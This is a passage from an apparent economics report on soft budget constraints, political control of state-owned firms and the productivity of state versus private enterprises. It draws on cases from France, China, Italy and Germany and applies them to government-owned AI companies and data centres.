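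Eric Lombard, the finance minister at the time of the offer, said the state was responsible for keeping the most strategic industrial capabilities going, Fortune (2025) reported. France got the activities it considers indispensable, but Atos kept Vision AI, a video-analytics business that had contributed more than a third of the operating margin of the package first discussed, according to Atos (2025). Bull's present managers have better grounds for expecting rescue than their predecessors ever had, since a French government is unlikely to close the company that builds its nuclear-weapons computers.

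### Loss-making firms and state banks in China

Chinese state firms that lose money usually get help from banks, which roll over loans the firms can't repay. Economists call companies that survive this way "zombies". *Resolving China's Zombies*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Lam, Schipke and colleagues (2017), looked for them in annual surveys of Chinese industrial firms from 1998 to 2013. The main test was whether a firm made persistent losses while paying below-market interest rates, which suggests that a creditor or the government was supporting it.

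The Chinese government had officially identified about 2,000 zombies among firms belonging to the central government, with assets worth about 4% of GDP, and more than 7,000 among firms belonging to local governments. Lam and colleagues estimate that zombies of all kinds owed about 6% of China's corporate debt in 2016, or roughly 8% of GDP. State-owned enterprises accounted for about half of the zombies' debt and a third of their jobs.

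State-owned zombie firms also stayed zombies longer. About 40% were still zombies five years later, compared with about 30% of all zombie firms.

Lam and colleagues found more zombie firms in provinces where company managers spent a larger share of their working time with government officials, and where the big state banks held more of the deposits. The first result recalls the Hungarian managers who did better by lobbying the ministry than by cutting costs. But that result is a correlation, and managers may visit officials because their firms are failing.

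Local governments in China have a strong reason to keep loss-making state firms open. Treasury & Risk (2016) reported that IMF staff estimated closing loss-making firms would eliminate 7.8 million jobs, 5 million of them in construction. The staff also put possible loan losses at about 7% of GDP, including losses on loans to private companies. Caixin's *IMF Sounds Warning to China Over Loans to Unprofitable Firms* (2018) describes local governments pressing banks to lend to weak state firms because the governments were reluctant to allow bankruptcies.

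A newer estimate points to a larger problem that extends well beyond state firms. *China debt overhang leads to rising share of 'zombie' firms* (Davis and Kelly, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) counts a firm as a zombie if its operating earnings don't cover its interest. By that measure, zombies held 5% of the assets of Chinese non-financial firms in 2018 and 16% in 2024. The property crash explains part of the rise, since the share in real estate went from 6% to 40%, but the share also reached 11% in manufacturing and 17% in services. The newer study covers private and state firms together and defines zombies differently from the earlier one, so the two sets of figures don't form a series.

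Davis and Kelly argue that the lending can continue because Chinese households can't easily move their savings abroad, which gives state-owned banks a steady supply of deposits to fund more loans to insolvent customers. A bank at greater risk of losing its deposits would stop making such loans sooner. Their explanation resembles the argument about owners with deep pockets.

Some weak firms do close. By 2017 the government had reportedly dealt with about 20% of the centrally owned zombies it had identified, but it didn't explain how. Bankruptcy courts handled more than 5,600 cases in 2016, twice as many as in 2014. Most zombies in the surveys stopped meeting the definition within five years. Recovery was more common after a firm reduced its debts, sold assets, or passed from state to private ownership, although Lam and colleagues warn that these changes may not have caused the recovery.

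### Tsinghua Unigroup

When China rescued the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, the owners lost their entire stakes but the business kept running. Tsinghua University had owned 51%, according to Yole Group. The other 49% had belonged to an investment company controlled by Zhao Weiguo, a property magnate who had headed Unigroup since 2009.

Under Zhao, Unigroup tried to buy the American memory maker Micron for $23 billion in 2015 and expanded into finance, energy and education, as the South China Morning Post reported. In June 2020 it had assets of 296.6 billion yuan and liabilities of 202.9 billion, according to Caixin's *Unigroup Clears Major Hurdle in Massive Revamp* (2021), so it was solvent on paper. Five months later it ran short of cash, and trading stopped in $2 billion of bonds it had guaranteed for foreign investors.

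In July 2021 a Beijing court ordered bankruptcy proceedings for Tsinghua Unigroup. A group of buyers led by the investment firms JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital offered 60 billion yuan, and creditors with more than 90% of the claims accepted the plan that December. Zhao had opposed it because it wiped out the existing shareholders, but his company eventually voted for it, according to China Economic Review. By July 2022 the buyers' holding company owned 100% of Unigroup, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup Completes Bankruptcy Reorganization* (2022).

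The extent to which this was a state rescue depends on who the buyers were, and sources describe them differently. Yole Group calls them two state-owned investment funds, while China Economic Review calls them private equity funds. The buying group also included a state investment company from Hubei province, which local media reported would take over Yangtze Memory Technologies, the memory-chip maker that Unigroup had backed.

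Unigroup's creditors took part of the loss. The plan gave them $8.94 billion in cash, plus shares in exchange for some of the debt they were owed, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Tsinghua Unigroup completes debt restructuring, ownership change*. The cash equaled about 30% of the liabilities Unigroup reported in 2020. Creditors with small secured claims were repaid in full.

Unigroup showed two signs of a soft budget before it defaulted. It borrowed more than its cash could support, and lenders kept lending, perhaps because they assumed that the state would stand behind a company majority-owned by China's most prestigious science university. If so, they expected a rescue that the state did not provide.

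In the refinancing model, a manager gains whenever the project survives. At Unigroup the business was refinanced, but Zhao's shares became worthless and new owners took control. A manager who expects to lose both the company and the job has little to gain from a rescue, so this kind of refinancing deters bad projects much better than Italy's loans to Alitalia did. The university also lost its stake, but losing state money may deter a public institution less than losing its own money would deter a private owner.

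### Wuhan Hongxin and the national chip fund

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing had a single local backer and received no second payment. The company started in late 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan on a factory for some of China's most advanced chips. The Wuhan government supported it strongly, and construction began in early 2018.

In November 2019 a court froze HSMC's bank account and land over a subcontractor's lawsuit for 41 million yuan, according to Jiemian's *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?*. The claim was tiny compared with the planned investment of 128 billion yuan. The subcontractor had gone unpaid because 112.3 billion yuan of that investment had never arrived, as a local government report revealed the following summer. HSMC had therefore received at most 15.7 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion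 Failed Chip Champ* (2021).

Wuhan took over the company, Sidney Leng reported in the South China Morning Post, but did not cover its shortfall. The city gave up on the project in February 2021, and the company closed that June without producing any chips for sale. Fortune (2024) blames the shortfall on three years of malpractice and fraud.

One Hongxin employee told Caixin (2021) that the speed of the collapse was a surprise because there had been speculation that Xiaomi or Huawei might take the company over. One person's hope of a private buyer is weak evidence of what the managers expected, and no evidence that they relied on the state. By the standard definition, Hongxin's budget constraint turned out to be hard.

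A hard budget didn't prevent the waste, however, perhaps because the founder stood to gain from launching the project even if it failed. Wuhan's mistake was not checking, before its first payment, whether the other investors existed and had the money.

The size of the funding gap probably also made it easier for Wuhan to refuse. A city can find another few billion yuan for a half-finished factory, but not 112 billion. If Hongxin's investors had delivered most of their money, Wuhan would have needed less to finish the factory and had a stronger case for spending it, and might well have paid.

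Beijing invests in the industry through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which the state set up in 2014 to buy stakes in chip companies. Corruption inquiries have reached people who ran the fund, and Fortune reported that prosecutors indicted one of them for bribery in March 2024. That May the state launched the fund's third phase with 344 billion yuan, more than either of the first two, so the scandal didn't reduce the total available. American export controls gave the government strong reasons to keep investing in chips whatever it thought of the fund's managers, and prosecuting them is itself a penalty. Even so, company managers across the industry could see that money would keep coming.

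### Private firms with political connections

Some of the rescued firms were not state-owned. Alitalia was mostly privately owned when it received the loans of 2017 and 2019, and Bull had been privatised by the time France lent it €450 million. The Italian and French governments rescued them because they cared about the air links and computers these firms provided.

In *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006) compared 450 politically connected firms in 35 countries with similar unconnected firms between 1997 and 2002. A firm counted as connected if, for example, a minister or member of parliament was one of its top officers or large shareholders. The researchers found that governments were significantly more likely to bail out the connected firms.

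The difference between connected and unconnected firms was especially large where the IMF or the World Bank was giving the country's government financial help. One explanation is that the outside money gave the government more to spend on connected firms, which fits the emphasis on how much money the rescuer has. Another is that countries need such help in a crisis, when connected firms also most need rescue, although the unconnected firms in the comparison went through the same crises.

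Among the firms that were bailed out, the connected ones performed significantly worse than the others, both at the time and afterwards. A government that chose firms by their prospects would not produce that pattern. But the study counts rescues and doesn't directly measure whether managers expected them or took more risks as a result. *Politics and Finance*, a review of later research by Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), also lists bailouts and cheaper debt among the benefits that companies get from political ties. Cheaper debt is closer to evidence that rescues are expected, because lenders set the interest rate before a firm needs rescuing, but it may also reflect the contracts that connected firms win.

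A state buyer can also rescue a private company without being generous to its creditors. In April 2026 creditors of Shanshan Group, a private Chinese battery-materials company with 44.6 billion yuan of debt, approved a plan that gives control to a state-owned group from Anhui province. The buyer and its parent are investing between 5 and 7.2 billion yuan, and creditors stand to recover 2.3% of their money in cash, according to Caixin (2026).

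## How politicians use the firms they control

Officials often want something in return for rescuing a firm, and if they control the firm they can simply ask for it. Political control means using a firm for ends such as jobs, favoured regions or favoured suppliers, in ways that hurt its performance. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) describes how French politicians chose to build Concorde instead of a jetliner with broader appeal, and how Italian state firms put factories in the south, where the ruling Christian Democrats had their strongest support.

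The owner in the refinancing model funds bad projects out of ignorance. Shleifer and Vishny accept that ignorance may explain bad investments in research, but they doubt that it explains Britain's coal mines, where politicians knew which pits were inefficient and kept them open. A government that owns an AI company could fund bad research because it doesn't know which projects will work, and it could also choose a data centre site that it knows costs more.

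### The bargain between politician and manager

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a politician wants a firm to employ *L* extra workers at a wage of *w* each. The workers produce nothing, but their support is worth *B*(*L*) to the politician. The firm earns a profit π before it hires them. Its managers and outside shareholders own a fraction α of that profit, and the treasury owns the rest.

The politician can persuade the managers to hire by arranging a subsidy, which costs the treasury *T* after allowing for its share of the profit. The subsidy costs the politician only *C*(*T*), the trouble it causes with the finance ministry and taxpayers. This is usually less than *T*, because the politician is spending other people's money. Either side can also pay the other privately, and *b* is the payment from the managers to the politician. The two then gain:

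politician: *B*(*L*) − *C*(*T*) + *b*

managers: α π + *T* − *wL* − *b*

Here the soft budget constraint is part of a deal, understood by both sides, in which the firm gets subsidies because it provides political services.

When private payments are free, the politician and the managers do best by maximising their joint gain and then dividing it. The payment *b* cancels out of the joint gain. They add workers until the last one is worth the wage, *B*′(*L*) = *w*, and draw subsidies until the last dollar costs the politician a dollar, *C*′(*T*) = 1. Neither condition depends on α or on who has the right to hire, so neither privatisation nor giving the managers control changes employment or subsidies. This is a version of the Coase theorem, under which parties who can bargain freely reach the same outcome whoever holds the legal rights. The outcome is good only for the politician and the managers,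 because taxpayers take no part in the bargain.

Most such payments are bribes, which are illegal in most countries. No court will enforce the deal, so a politician who has taken the money can ask for more. Shleifer and Vishny therefore think limited payments are the more realistic case, in which it matters a great deal who makes the firm's decisions.

### Choosing a site for a data centre

Suppose a company plans a data centre that would earn $100 million over its life beside a hydroelectric dam. A site in the minister's home region would cost $60 million more. The jobs and publicity there are worth $40 million to the minister, and each dollar of subsidy causes the minister 30 cents' worth of political trouble. The company's shareholders own all the profit.

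| What the two can exchange | Minister decides | Company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Private payments | Dam; the company pays the minister $40–60 million | Dam; no payment |
| Nothing | Home region; the company bears the $60 million | Dam |
| Subsidies only | Home region; no subsidy | Home region; the treasury pays at least $60 million |

If the minister and the company can pay each other privately, the data centre stays beside the dam no matter who decides, because moving it would cost the company more than the minister would gain. Without such payments, a minister who controls the decision moves the centre.

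The bottom right-hand cell is the least obvious. A company that controls the decision will move for $60 million or more, and the minister would pay up to $133 million, where the political cost (0.3 × 133) offsets the $40 million gain. Control has therefore made the company's budget softer. Shleifer and Vishny find the same result in general: when managers gain control and can't exchange bribes, the firm has fewer unneeded workers and larger subsidies. They suggest that something like this happened in Russia in the late 1980s.

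Subsidising a visibly profitable company can cause a scandal. If that risk stops the minister from paying a company that earns $100 million to move its data centre, the centre stays beside the dam. Loss-making firms lack this protection because a government can always justify a subsidy by saying it saves jobs, and a young AI company may lose money for years.

The manager also needs a stake in the profit to have a financial reason to object. At a wholly state-owned company, the manager has none, because the extra $60 million comes out of money that would have gone to the treasury. The minister's political cost is then $18 million (0.3 × 60), so a minister who stood to gain only $15 million would leave a state-owned centre beside the dam. The same minister would move a private company's centre if able to, because private shareholders would pay. Shleifer and Vishny therefore warn against selling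 a firm while politicians keep control of its decisions. A government that sold shares in a national AI company but kept a veto over its sites and suppliers would run that risk.

### State banks and elections

The best measurements of political control come from banks, because researchers can compare the interest rates on their loans. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, studied Italy, where state-owned banks held 58% of bank assets in 1995. Until 1993, a parliamentary commission with seats divided in proportion to party strength appointed the banks' directors and top managers.

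Sapienza used data on the credit lines of 6,968 companies between 1991 and 1995 to compare what state and private banks charged the same company, or a closely similar one, in the same year. All the banks could see the same credit score for each borrower. After adjusting for differences between the banks, Sapienza found that state banks charged 44 basis points (0.44 percentage points) less, which is €44,000 a year on a €10 million loan.

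The discounts on state bank loans were larger in the poor south, as they might be under a good public policy, but the borrowers had plenty of unused credit at private banks, and the largest firms got the largest discounts. Sapienza identified the party of the chairperson at 36 state banks and matched it to local election results. Banks charged less where the chairperson's party was stronger. A bank chaired by a Christian Democrat charged 12.5 basis points less in Avellino, where the party won 52% of the vote, than in Bolzano, where it won 7%. That is only €12,500 a year on a €10 million loan, but it is hard to see why a development policy would tie interest rates to a party's share of the vote.

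In *Politicians and banks*, Dinç (2005) compared lending by state-owned and private banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000, using the ten largest banks in most countries. A bank counted as state-owned if the government controlled at least 20% of it. Dinç compared the two types within each country, in election years and in other years, so that an economic boom affecting both would not distort the result. In the 19 emerging economies, state banks increased their lending in election years, relative to private banks, by about 11% of their total loans. This was about 0.5% of the median country's GDP per election for each state-owned bank. Dinç found no effect in the 17 developed economies.

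Government-owned firms in rich countries can also invest more ahead of elections. *Doubling Down Political Budget Cycles* (Asatryan, Christofzik and Nover, 2025) examines more than 10,500 firms owned by German municipalities from 2002 to 2019. Local elections fall in different years in different states, which separates the effect of elections from national trends. The firms' investment per resident was 3.4–4.1% higher in the year before an election than in the election year. The peak was clearest in services that voters notice, such as public transport and sports facilities, and smaller where no owner had a clear majority. The paper also describes a study of India in which state firms announced more and larger projects around elections and private firms did not.

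Politicians can use the same power to punish. Bircan and Saka (2020) found in *Lending cycles and real outcomes* that Turkish state banks adjusted their lending around local elections according to how close the contest was and which party the mayor belonged to. Firms in opposition areas got less credit, and their assets, sales and employment fell.

These costs don't always appear in a bank's overall results. In *State-owned commercial banks*, Panizza (2023) found no difference in profitability between state and private banks in recent data from emerging and developing economies. State banks there also cut their lending less in downturns. Political lending may be too small a part of their business to affect average profits, or it may have declined since the 1990s. Either way, political control of an AI company would be hard to detect from its annual accounts.

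### Party committees in Chinese state firms

In China the Communist Party's personnel office has appointed the top managers of the central government's state firms since 2003. In 2015 Beijing also told state firms to write the party's role into their corporate charters. *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, summarises a study by Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt of 3,446 listed companies. By the end of 2018 about a tenth of state firms still hadn't complied. Almost all the amendments by state firms contained symbolic clauses, but only 52% gave the party powers over personnel and 58% powers over decisions. Nearly 6% of private firms also amended their charters, though the policy didn't apply to them, and most chose symbolic wording. Since 2024 Chinese company law has given party branches a formal say in major decisions.

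*Political Party and Firm Value, Evidence from Political Control Shift in SOEs*, by Cao, Goh and Lin, found that state firms' shares fell abnormally in both mainland China and Hong Kong when control shifted to the party. The losses were smaller at firms with independent boards, good auditors and transparent accounts.

State firms that amended their charters, however, later performed better. *When does ownership matter* compares 760 firms that did so between 2016 and 2020 with firms that did not. After the amendments, return on equity improved by 18.6%, productivity rose by 7.3% and the firms filed 13.4% more patents. The gains were greatest where managers had been least accountable, and spending on executive perks fell.

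The two findings are compatible if the party mainly supervised managers whom nobody had been watching. A 2013 government audit found that fraud and self-dealing were common in central state firms. Investors may have feared political interference and underestimated the value of that supervision. But a committee strong enough to stop a manager from stealing can also make the firm hire people it doesn't need, and an average improvement in profit doesn't show how often that happens.

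Talavera, Yin and Zhang estimated how much each Chinese state firm would normally borrow, based on similar private firms, and treated any debt above that as excess. The excess was larger where local politicians faced more pressure over unemployment. This link was stronger for firms owned by local governments and where officials had more to gain from promotion. The pattern is close to what Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts if promotion takes the place of votes, since greater political competition raises *B*(*L*) and with it both jobs and subsidies.

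### Chips, sites and what a model may say

An AI data centre employs few people once it is running, so politicians have less to gain from its payroll than from a coal mine's. They have more to gain from influencing the choice of supplier, the location and the model's answers.

The clearest case so far concerns suppliers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The rule was a condition of the funding, so it also covered private companies that had accepted state money. By June 2026 the government was drafting a five-year plan for a national data-centre network that would cost about $295 billion and use 80% domestic technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out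 Nvidia*). If the 80% refers to spending, Chinese suppliers could expect about $236 billion of orders. Domestic-technology rules can therefore soften the chipmakers' budget constraints, even though they burden the data centres.

A government also has a serious reason for such a rule, because a domestic chip industry protects the country if it is cut off from foreign chips. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new American restrictions will limit Chinese access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad, and that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays. No single data centre operator would pay for that protection if it could choose its own supplier.

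In Europe the political question is where to build AI computing centres. By October 2025 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, had chosen 19 "AI factories", which also support start-ups and researchers, in 16 member states. National governments share the cost, and each has an obvious interest in hosting a site. Shleifer and Vishny cite Airbus, a joint venture of several European countries, as a company whose locations pleased politicians but did not minimise costs. Spreading the machines out gives more researchers a centre nearby and puts less strain on any one electricity grid, but 19 medium-sized machines can't easily work together on one large training run. The same trade-off applies to the EU's planned gigafactories.

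Governments also influence the answers AI models give. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and they bind private and state-owned companies alike. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". China acted as a regulator and the US as a customer, so neither had to own the companies. The main advantage of ownership is that a government that appoints the chief executive can ask for changes to a model's answers without publishing a rule that anybody could challenge.

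### Public purposes and hidden burdens

A government may reasonably want domestic chips, a site in a poor region, or a model that works well in a minority language. The difference between pursuing these aims and political abuse is usually whether the government says what it wants, estimates the cost and pays for it.

Suppose a state data centre costs $300 million and would earn $320 million with the chips its managers prefer. The ministry insists on domestic chips that do 30% less work for the same money, so revenue falls to $224 million and the centre loses $76 million. If the ministry pays the centre $96 million for using domestic chips, its profit returns to $20 million. If the managers then overspend by $40 million, the accounts will show a loss of $20 million, and the ministry will know that the managers caused it.

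If the ministry pays nothing, the same overspending raises the loss from $76 million to $116 million. The managers can attribute all of it to the chips. The ministry has no figure of its own to compare with theirs and, having caused part of the loss, is in a weak position to refuse help. A policy burden can produce a soft budget in this way. Some countries require the state to pay its firms explicitly for public tasks.

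Politicians are tempted to place hidden burdens on state-owned firms because the cost stays out of the government's budget. Germany's "debt brake", a constitutional limit on government borrowing, took full effect for the states in 2020. *State-owned enterprises, fiscal transparency, and the circumvention of fiscal rules* (Heinemann, Nover and Steger, 2025) found that as the deadline approached, state-owned firms in the states under most pressure lost more equity and took on more debt than firms elsewhere. This suggests that governments moved costs to their firms. A strict limit on a ministry's spending may therefore do little to harden the budget constraint of its AI company if the company can borrow on its own account.

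### When the state is owner, customer and regulator

A government may own an AI company, buy its services and regulate it, and these roles conflict. Suppose a safety review would delay a new model by six months and cost the company $200 million in profit. An independent regulator would weigh the risk to the public. A ministry that receives the company's dividends would also count the $200 million as its own loss, and a ministry waiting to use the model would also consider the delay. Fines are much less effective against a wholly state-owned company, because they move money from one public account to another. Approving a private competitor's model could reduce the value of the state's own company.

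Assigning ownership and regulation to separate agencies helps only if the agencies can disagree. China separates these roles, but the Communist Party has authority over all the agencies. The US government has a mild version of this conflict of interest because it holds shares in Intel and also writes the export rules for chips.

The company can also gain influence over its owner. Shleifer and Vishny contrast their model with one by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in which well-meaning politicians know too little about a firm's costs, and managers win over the officials who supervise them. They think this account best suits new and uncertain projects, and AI is one. A ministry that owns an AI company will probably depend on the company's engineers to judge whether a training run failed through bad luck or bad management. If public offices already run on its model, the government can't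 credibly threaten to close the company, because a closure would disrupt the government's own work. Managers can then use the company's position as the state's only supplier to get money from the state as its owner.

### Private influence and how to tell the difference

Private AI companies also influence governments. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that investors and executives, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules. *The Costs of Political Influence* (Desai and Olofsgård, 2011) models political connections as an exchange in which a firm receives economic favours and has to give politicians something in return. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a minister can also use subsidies to buy favours from a private company.

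Privatisation doesn't end political influence, but that doesn't mean the problem is equally bad under state and private ownership. A private company that controls its own decisions can refuse a minister, who must then offer a subsidy that others may notice or make a threat that a court may stop. The head of a state company can lose their job for refusing. On the other hand, a private company keeps the gains from a favourable rule, so it has more reason than a state manager to lobby for one.

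A firm that has captured its government should also earn more than similar firms without connections, through contracts, protection or weak regulation. A firm under political control should have higher costs than similar private firms, or more debt, as Talavera and colleagues found in China. Some firms will show both patterns, because a politician may protect a firm's market in return for its accepting a costly site. Researchers therefore need to measure favours in both directions.

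The bank studies suggest ways to test whether politicians use state-owned AI companies for political ends. Researchers could follow Dinç and check whether these companies announce more data centres before elections than private ones in the same country. They could follow Sapienza and check whether the same state cloud company charges less, or builds sooner, in areas where the governing party is strong. They could also study cases where control changed but ownership did not, such as the Chinese charter amendments, to see whether the right to make decisions matters separately from who receives the profit.

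State AI companies are too few and too young for such tests to be very informative yet. Humain was founded only in 2025, and Saudi Arabia has no national elections to compare. Governments could make this research much easier by publishing the cost and ranking of every candidate site before a minister chooses one.

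## How productive state firms are

Political interference and expected rescues should both reduce what a firm produces from the labour and capital it uses. Economists have compared the productivity of state and private firms for decades, and state firms usually do worse. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from public ownership itself and how much from weak competition or a soft budget. The distinction matters for AI because a government can expose its own company to competition, or refuse to cover its losses, without selling it.

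### Measuring productivity

The simplest measure is value added per worker, where value added is a firm's sales minus the materials and services it buys. A firm can raise this figure just by buying more machines, so economists prefer total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. If the two matter equally, the formula is

*A* = *Q* / √(*K* × *L*),

where *Q* is value added, *K* is capital and *L* is labour.

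Suppose a private company has 1,000 staff and $100 million of equipment, and adds $100 million of value a year. A state company with the same number of staff has $400 million of equipment and adds $150 million. The state company produces 50% more per worker. But if output rises with the square root of capital, four times the equipment should let it produce twice as much as the private company, so its total factor productivity is 25% lower.

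Subsidies can also make profits misleading. If each company pays $50 million in wages, and equipment costs 25% of its price each year in depreciation and finance, the private company earns $25 million and the state company breaks even. If grants and cheap loans cut the state company's annual equipment costs to 10% of the price, it earns $60 million and looks like the better business.

### Why the comparison is hard

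Governments don't choose at random which firms to keep. Megginson and Netter (2001) warn in *From State to Market*, a survey of privatisation research, that governments tend to sell their healthiest firms first, especially when they sell shares to the public. Those firms might have done well under state ownership too. In China the state was more inclined to sell or close weak firms, which can make privatisation look less effective than it was.

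State firms may also have to serve customers at a loss. A phone company that must connect remote villages will have low output per worker even if its managers run it well. Others hold monopolies, and a privatised monopoly can increase its sales per worker by raising its prices. Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes tried to measure this in one of the survey's studies, which examined 218 Mexican firms that the government had sold by 1992. Operating profitability rose by 24 percentage points, and they attributed 5% of the improvement to higher prices, 31% to transfers from workers who lost their jobs, and the remaining 64% to productivity.

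Productivity gains may not reach the public. When Britain broke up and sold its state electricity generator in 1990, costs fell by a lasting 5%, but producers and their shareholders received more than the entire gain, leaving consumers and the government worse off.

### Before and after a sale

Many researchers compare each privatised firm with itself before the sale, which avoids the need to find a comparable private firm. Megginson and Netter pooled three such studies, which cover about 200 companies in 41 countries and compare average performance in the three years before a sale with the three years after it. Profit rose from 8.6% of sales to 12.6%, and investment rose from 14% of sales to 19%. Sales per employee rose by 19% after inflation, and about four-fifths of the firms improved on this measure. Average employment hardly changed, so mass redundancies don't explain the improvement.

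In these studies, the effect of a growing economy can look like the effect of a sale. After two researchers adjusted for changes at other Chilean companies, the gains in output and employment at 22 privatised Chilean firms were no longer statistically significant. Another group estimated how 12 large firms, mostly airlines and utilities in four countries, would have performed if the state had kept them. They found that society gained from 11 of the 12 privatisations, and the average net gain was 26% of the firm's revenue before privatisation.

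### Chinese firms after 1998

China provides the most evidence because the state treated its firms in different ways at the same time. Under the slogan "grasp the large, let go of the small", it merged its biggest firms into groups, told their managers to make profits, and sold or closed many of the rest. Hsieh and Song (2015), in *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small*, used the national survey of industrial firms to track the results. Of about 50,700 state firms in 1998, 38,100 had closed by 2007, 5,000 had become private and 7,600 were still state-controlled.

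Closure rates suggest that state firms' budget constraints hardened. From 1991 to 1995, less than 1% of state firms closed each year, compared with about 13% of private firms. From 1998 to 2007, about 13% of state firms closed each year.

The table shows each group's productivity as a percentage of that of private firms in the same industry that operated throughout. The percentages are converted from Hsieh and Song's averages, which they report in logarithms.

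| State firms in 1998 or later | Value added per worker, 1998 | Value added per worker, 2007 | Value added per unit of capital, 1998 | Value added per unit of capital, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by 2007 | 32% | – | 29% | – |
| Sold by 2007 | 59% | 76% | 42% | 57% |
| Kept by the state | 60% | 72% | 35% | 47% |
| Founded by the state after 1998 | – | 111% | – | 75% |

Firms that the state kept did almost as well as those it sold. Both groups closed much of the gap with private firms in output per worker, probably because they shed unneeded staff. The firms the state kept cut more than three million jobs. But both groups still used far more capital than private firms for the same output. Hsieh and Song note that the privatised firms still seemed to get capital on the same terms as state firms. If so, selling a firm did not fully harden its budget constraint.

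In Hsieh and Song's model, closures and sales of state firms together account for only about 3% of industrial growth between 1998 and 2007. Reformed and newly founded state firms account for 21%, and the growth of private firms accounts for most of the rest. Closing a firm frees its workers and machines for other firms but also ends its own output, and in this model the two effects almost cancelled out. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that firms in an industry share the same basic technology and charge the same mark-up over costs.

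### Cheap capital or real improvement

Berkowitz, Ma and Nishioka (2015), in *Recasting the Iron Rice Bowl*, found that profits at Chinese state manufacturers rose from 2.8% of value added in 1998 to 21.6% in 2007, slightly above the level at other firms. They investigated whether the state firms had become more productive or were just getting cheaper inputs.

Their answer depends on how easily a firm can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2 and the price of capital halves relative to wages, the firm uses four times as much capital per worker, and its spending on capital doubles relative to its wage bill. If it used to spend equally on both, labour's share of the total falls from a half to a third. A state firm that pays little for its capital can then report much of the difference as profit.

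Berkowitz and colleagues estimated that the elasticity was above 1 in most of 136 manufacturing industries, so cheaper capital raised profits. Capital per worker grew by 151% in state firms, compared with 86% in private firms. Political pressure to employ unneeded workers also fell by about half. Most state firms remained less productive than private and foreign ones, but those with the strongest links to the central government, which produced 26% of state firms' output in 2007, were as productive as private firms.

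These findings are gloomier than Hsieh and Song's, perhaps partly because the researchers identified state firms differently. Berkowitz and colleagues relied mainly on a firm's legal registration. Hsieh and Song looked at who controlled the firm, and found that almost half of the firms under state control in 2007 were registered as some kind of private company. *Recasting the Iron Rice Bowl* may therefore exclude some of the best-run state firms from its state group.

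Chen, Igami and colleagues (2018) were much more favourable to selling firms in *Privatization and Productivity in China*. They estimated that privatisation raised total factor productivity by 43% at first and by a further 50% later. Their method corrected for the government's choice of which firms to sell and used the timing of managers' decisions to separate productivity from good market conditions. Most of the new owners were the firms' existing managers, who gained more freedom over products, technology and pay. Gains were larger in consumer goods, while in industries the state considered strategic, such as cars, they were negligible or the estimates were unreliable.

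In Hsieh and Song's data, the firms the state later sold were about as productive per worker in 1998 as those it kept, so selection can't easily explain the whole disagreement with them. Measuring total factor productivity directly may explain more of it. Estimates this large deserve some caution, but the weak results in strategic industries are relevant to AI whichever method is better, because governments usually treat AI as strategic.

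### Ownership without privatisation

A few unusual cases help separate the effects of state ownership from those of the conditions that usually accompany it. During the Second World War the US government seized German and Japanese shareholdings in American companies and kept some of them for up to 23 years. Stacey Kole and Harold Mulherin studied 17 of these companies, in which the government held between 35% and 100% of the shares. They could compare only five with private rivals, and those five performed about as well as the rivals did. The government behaved as a passive investor, intended to sell, and left the companies to compete.

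In the 1980s, the state-owned railway Canadian National was much less productive than its private rival, Canadian Pacific. It caught up between 1992 and 1995, while the government was preparing to sell it, and moved ahead after the sale. Expecting a sale may have been enough to change how managers behaved.

In January 1990 Poland freed prices, let in foreign competitors, and told state firms that it would not bail them out. Banks also lent less freely. Most manufacturing firms improved over the next three years, although the government had not yet begun large-scale privatisation. Brian Pinto, Marek Belka and Stefan Krajewski studied these firms and attributed much of the improvement to harder budgets and the government's believable refusal to rescue them. But competition arrived in the same month, and managers may also have been trying to impress future private owners.

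Other evidence suggests that ownership itself affects productivity. Isaac Ehrlich and colleagues followed 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983 and estimated that full private ownership added 1.6–2.0 percentage points a year to long-run productivity growth, enough to make an airline about a fifth more productive after a decade. The strength of competition did not change the result, and selling only part of an airline had little effect. In India, the efficiency of state firms rose during government efficiency campaigns and fell afterwards, which suggests that a public owner can impose discipline more easily than it can maintain it.

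### What soft budgets cost

In *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, Djankov and Murrell (2002) reviewed more than 100 studies of firms in former communist countries. Thirty-one analyses from 11 of these studies tested whether firms performed better when their budgets became harder. On average they did, and the effect was statistically significant.

Continued soft finance reduced Bulgarian firms' productivity growth by about 3 percentage points a year from 1992 to 1995. Russian firms that received soft finance had labour productivity growth about 6% lower than those that did not.

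All such estimates have a problem with cause and effect. Governments rescue firms because they perform badly, so rescued firms would look worse even if rescues did no harm. Djankov and Murrell gave more weight to studies that tried to deal with this, and the combined result remained significant but became much weaker for Russia and other former Soviet countries. They acknowledge that weighting can't remove the problem.

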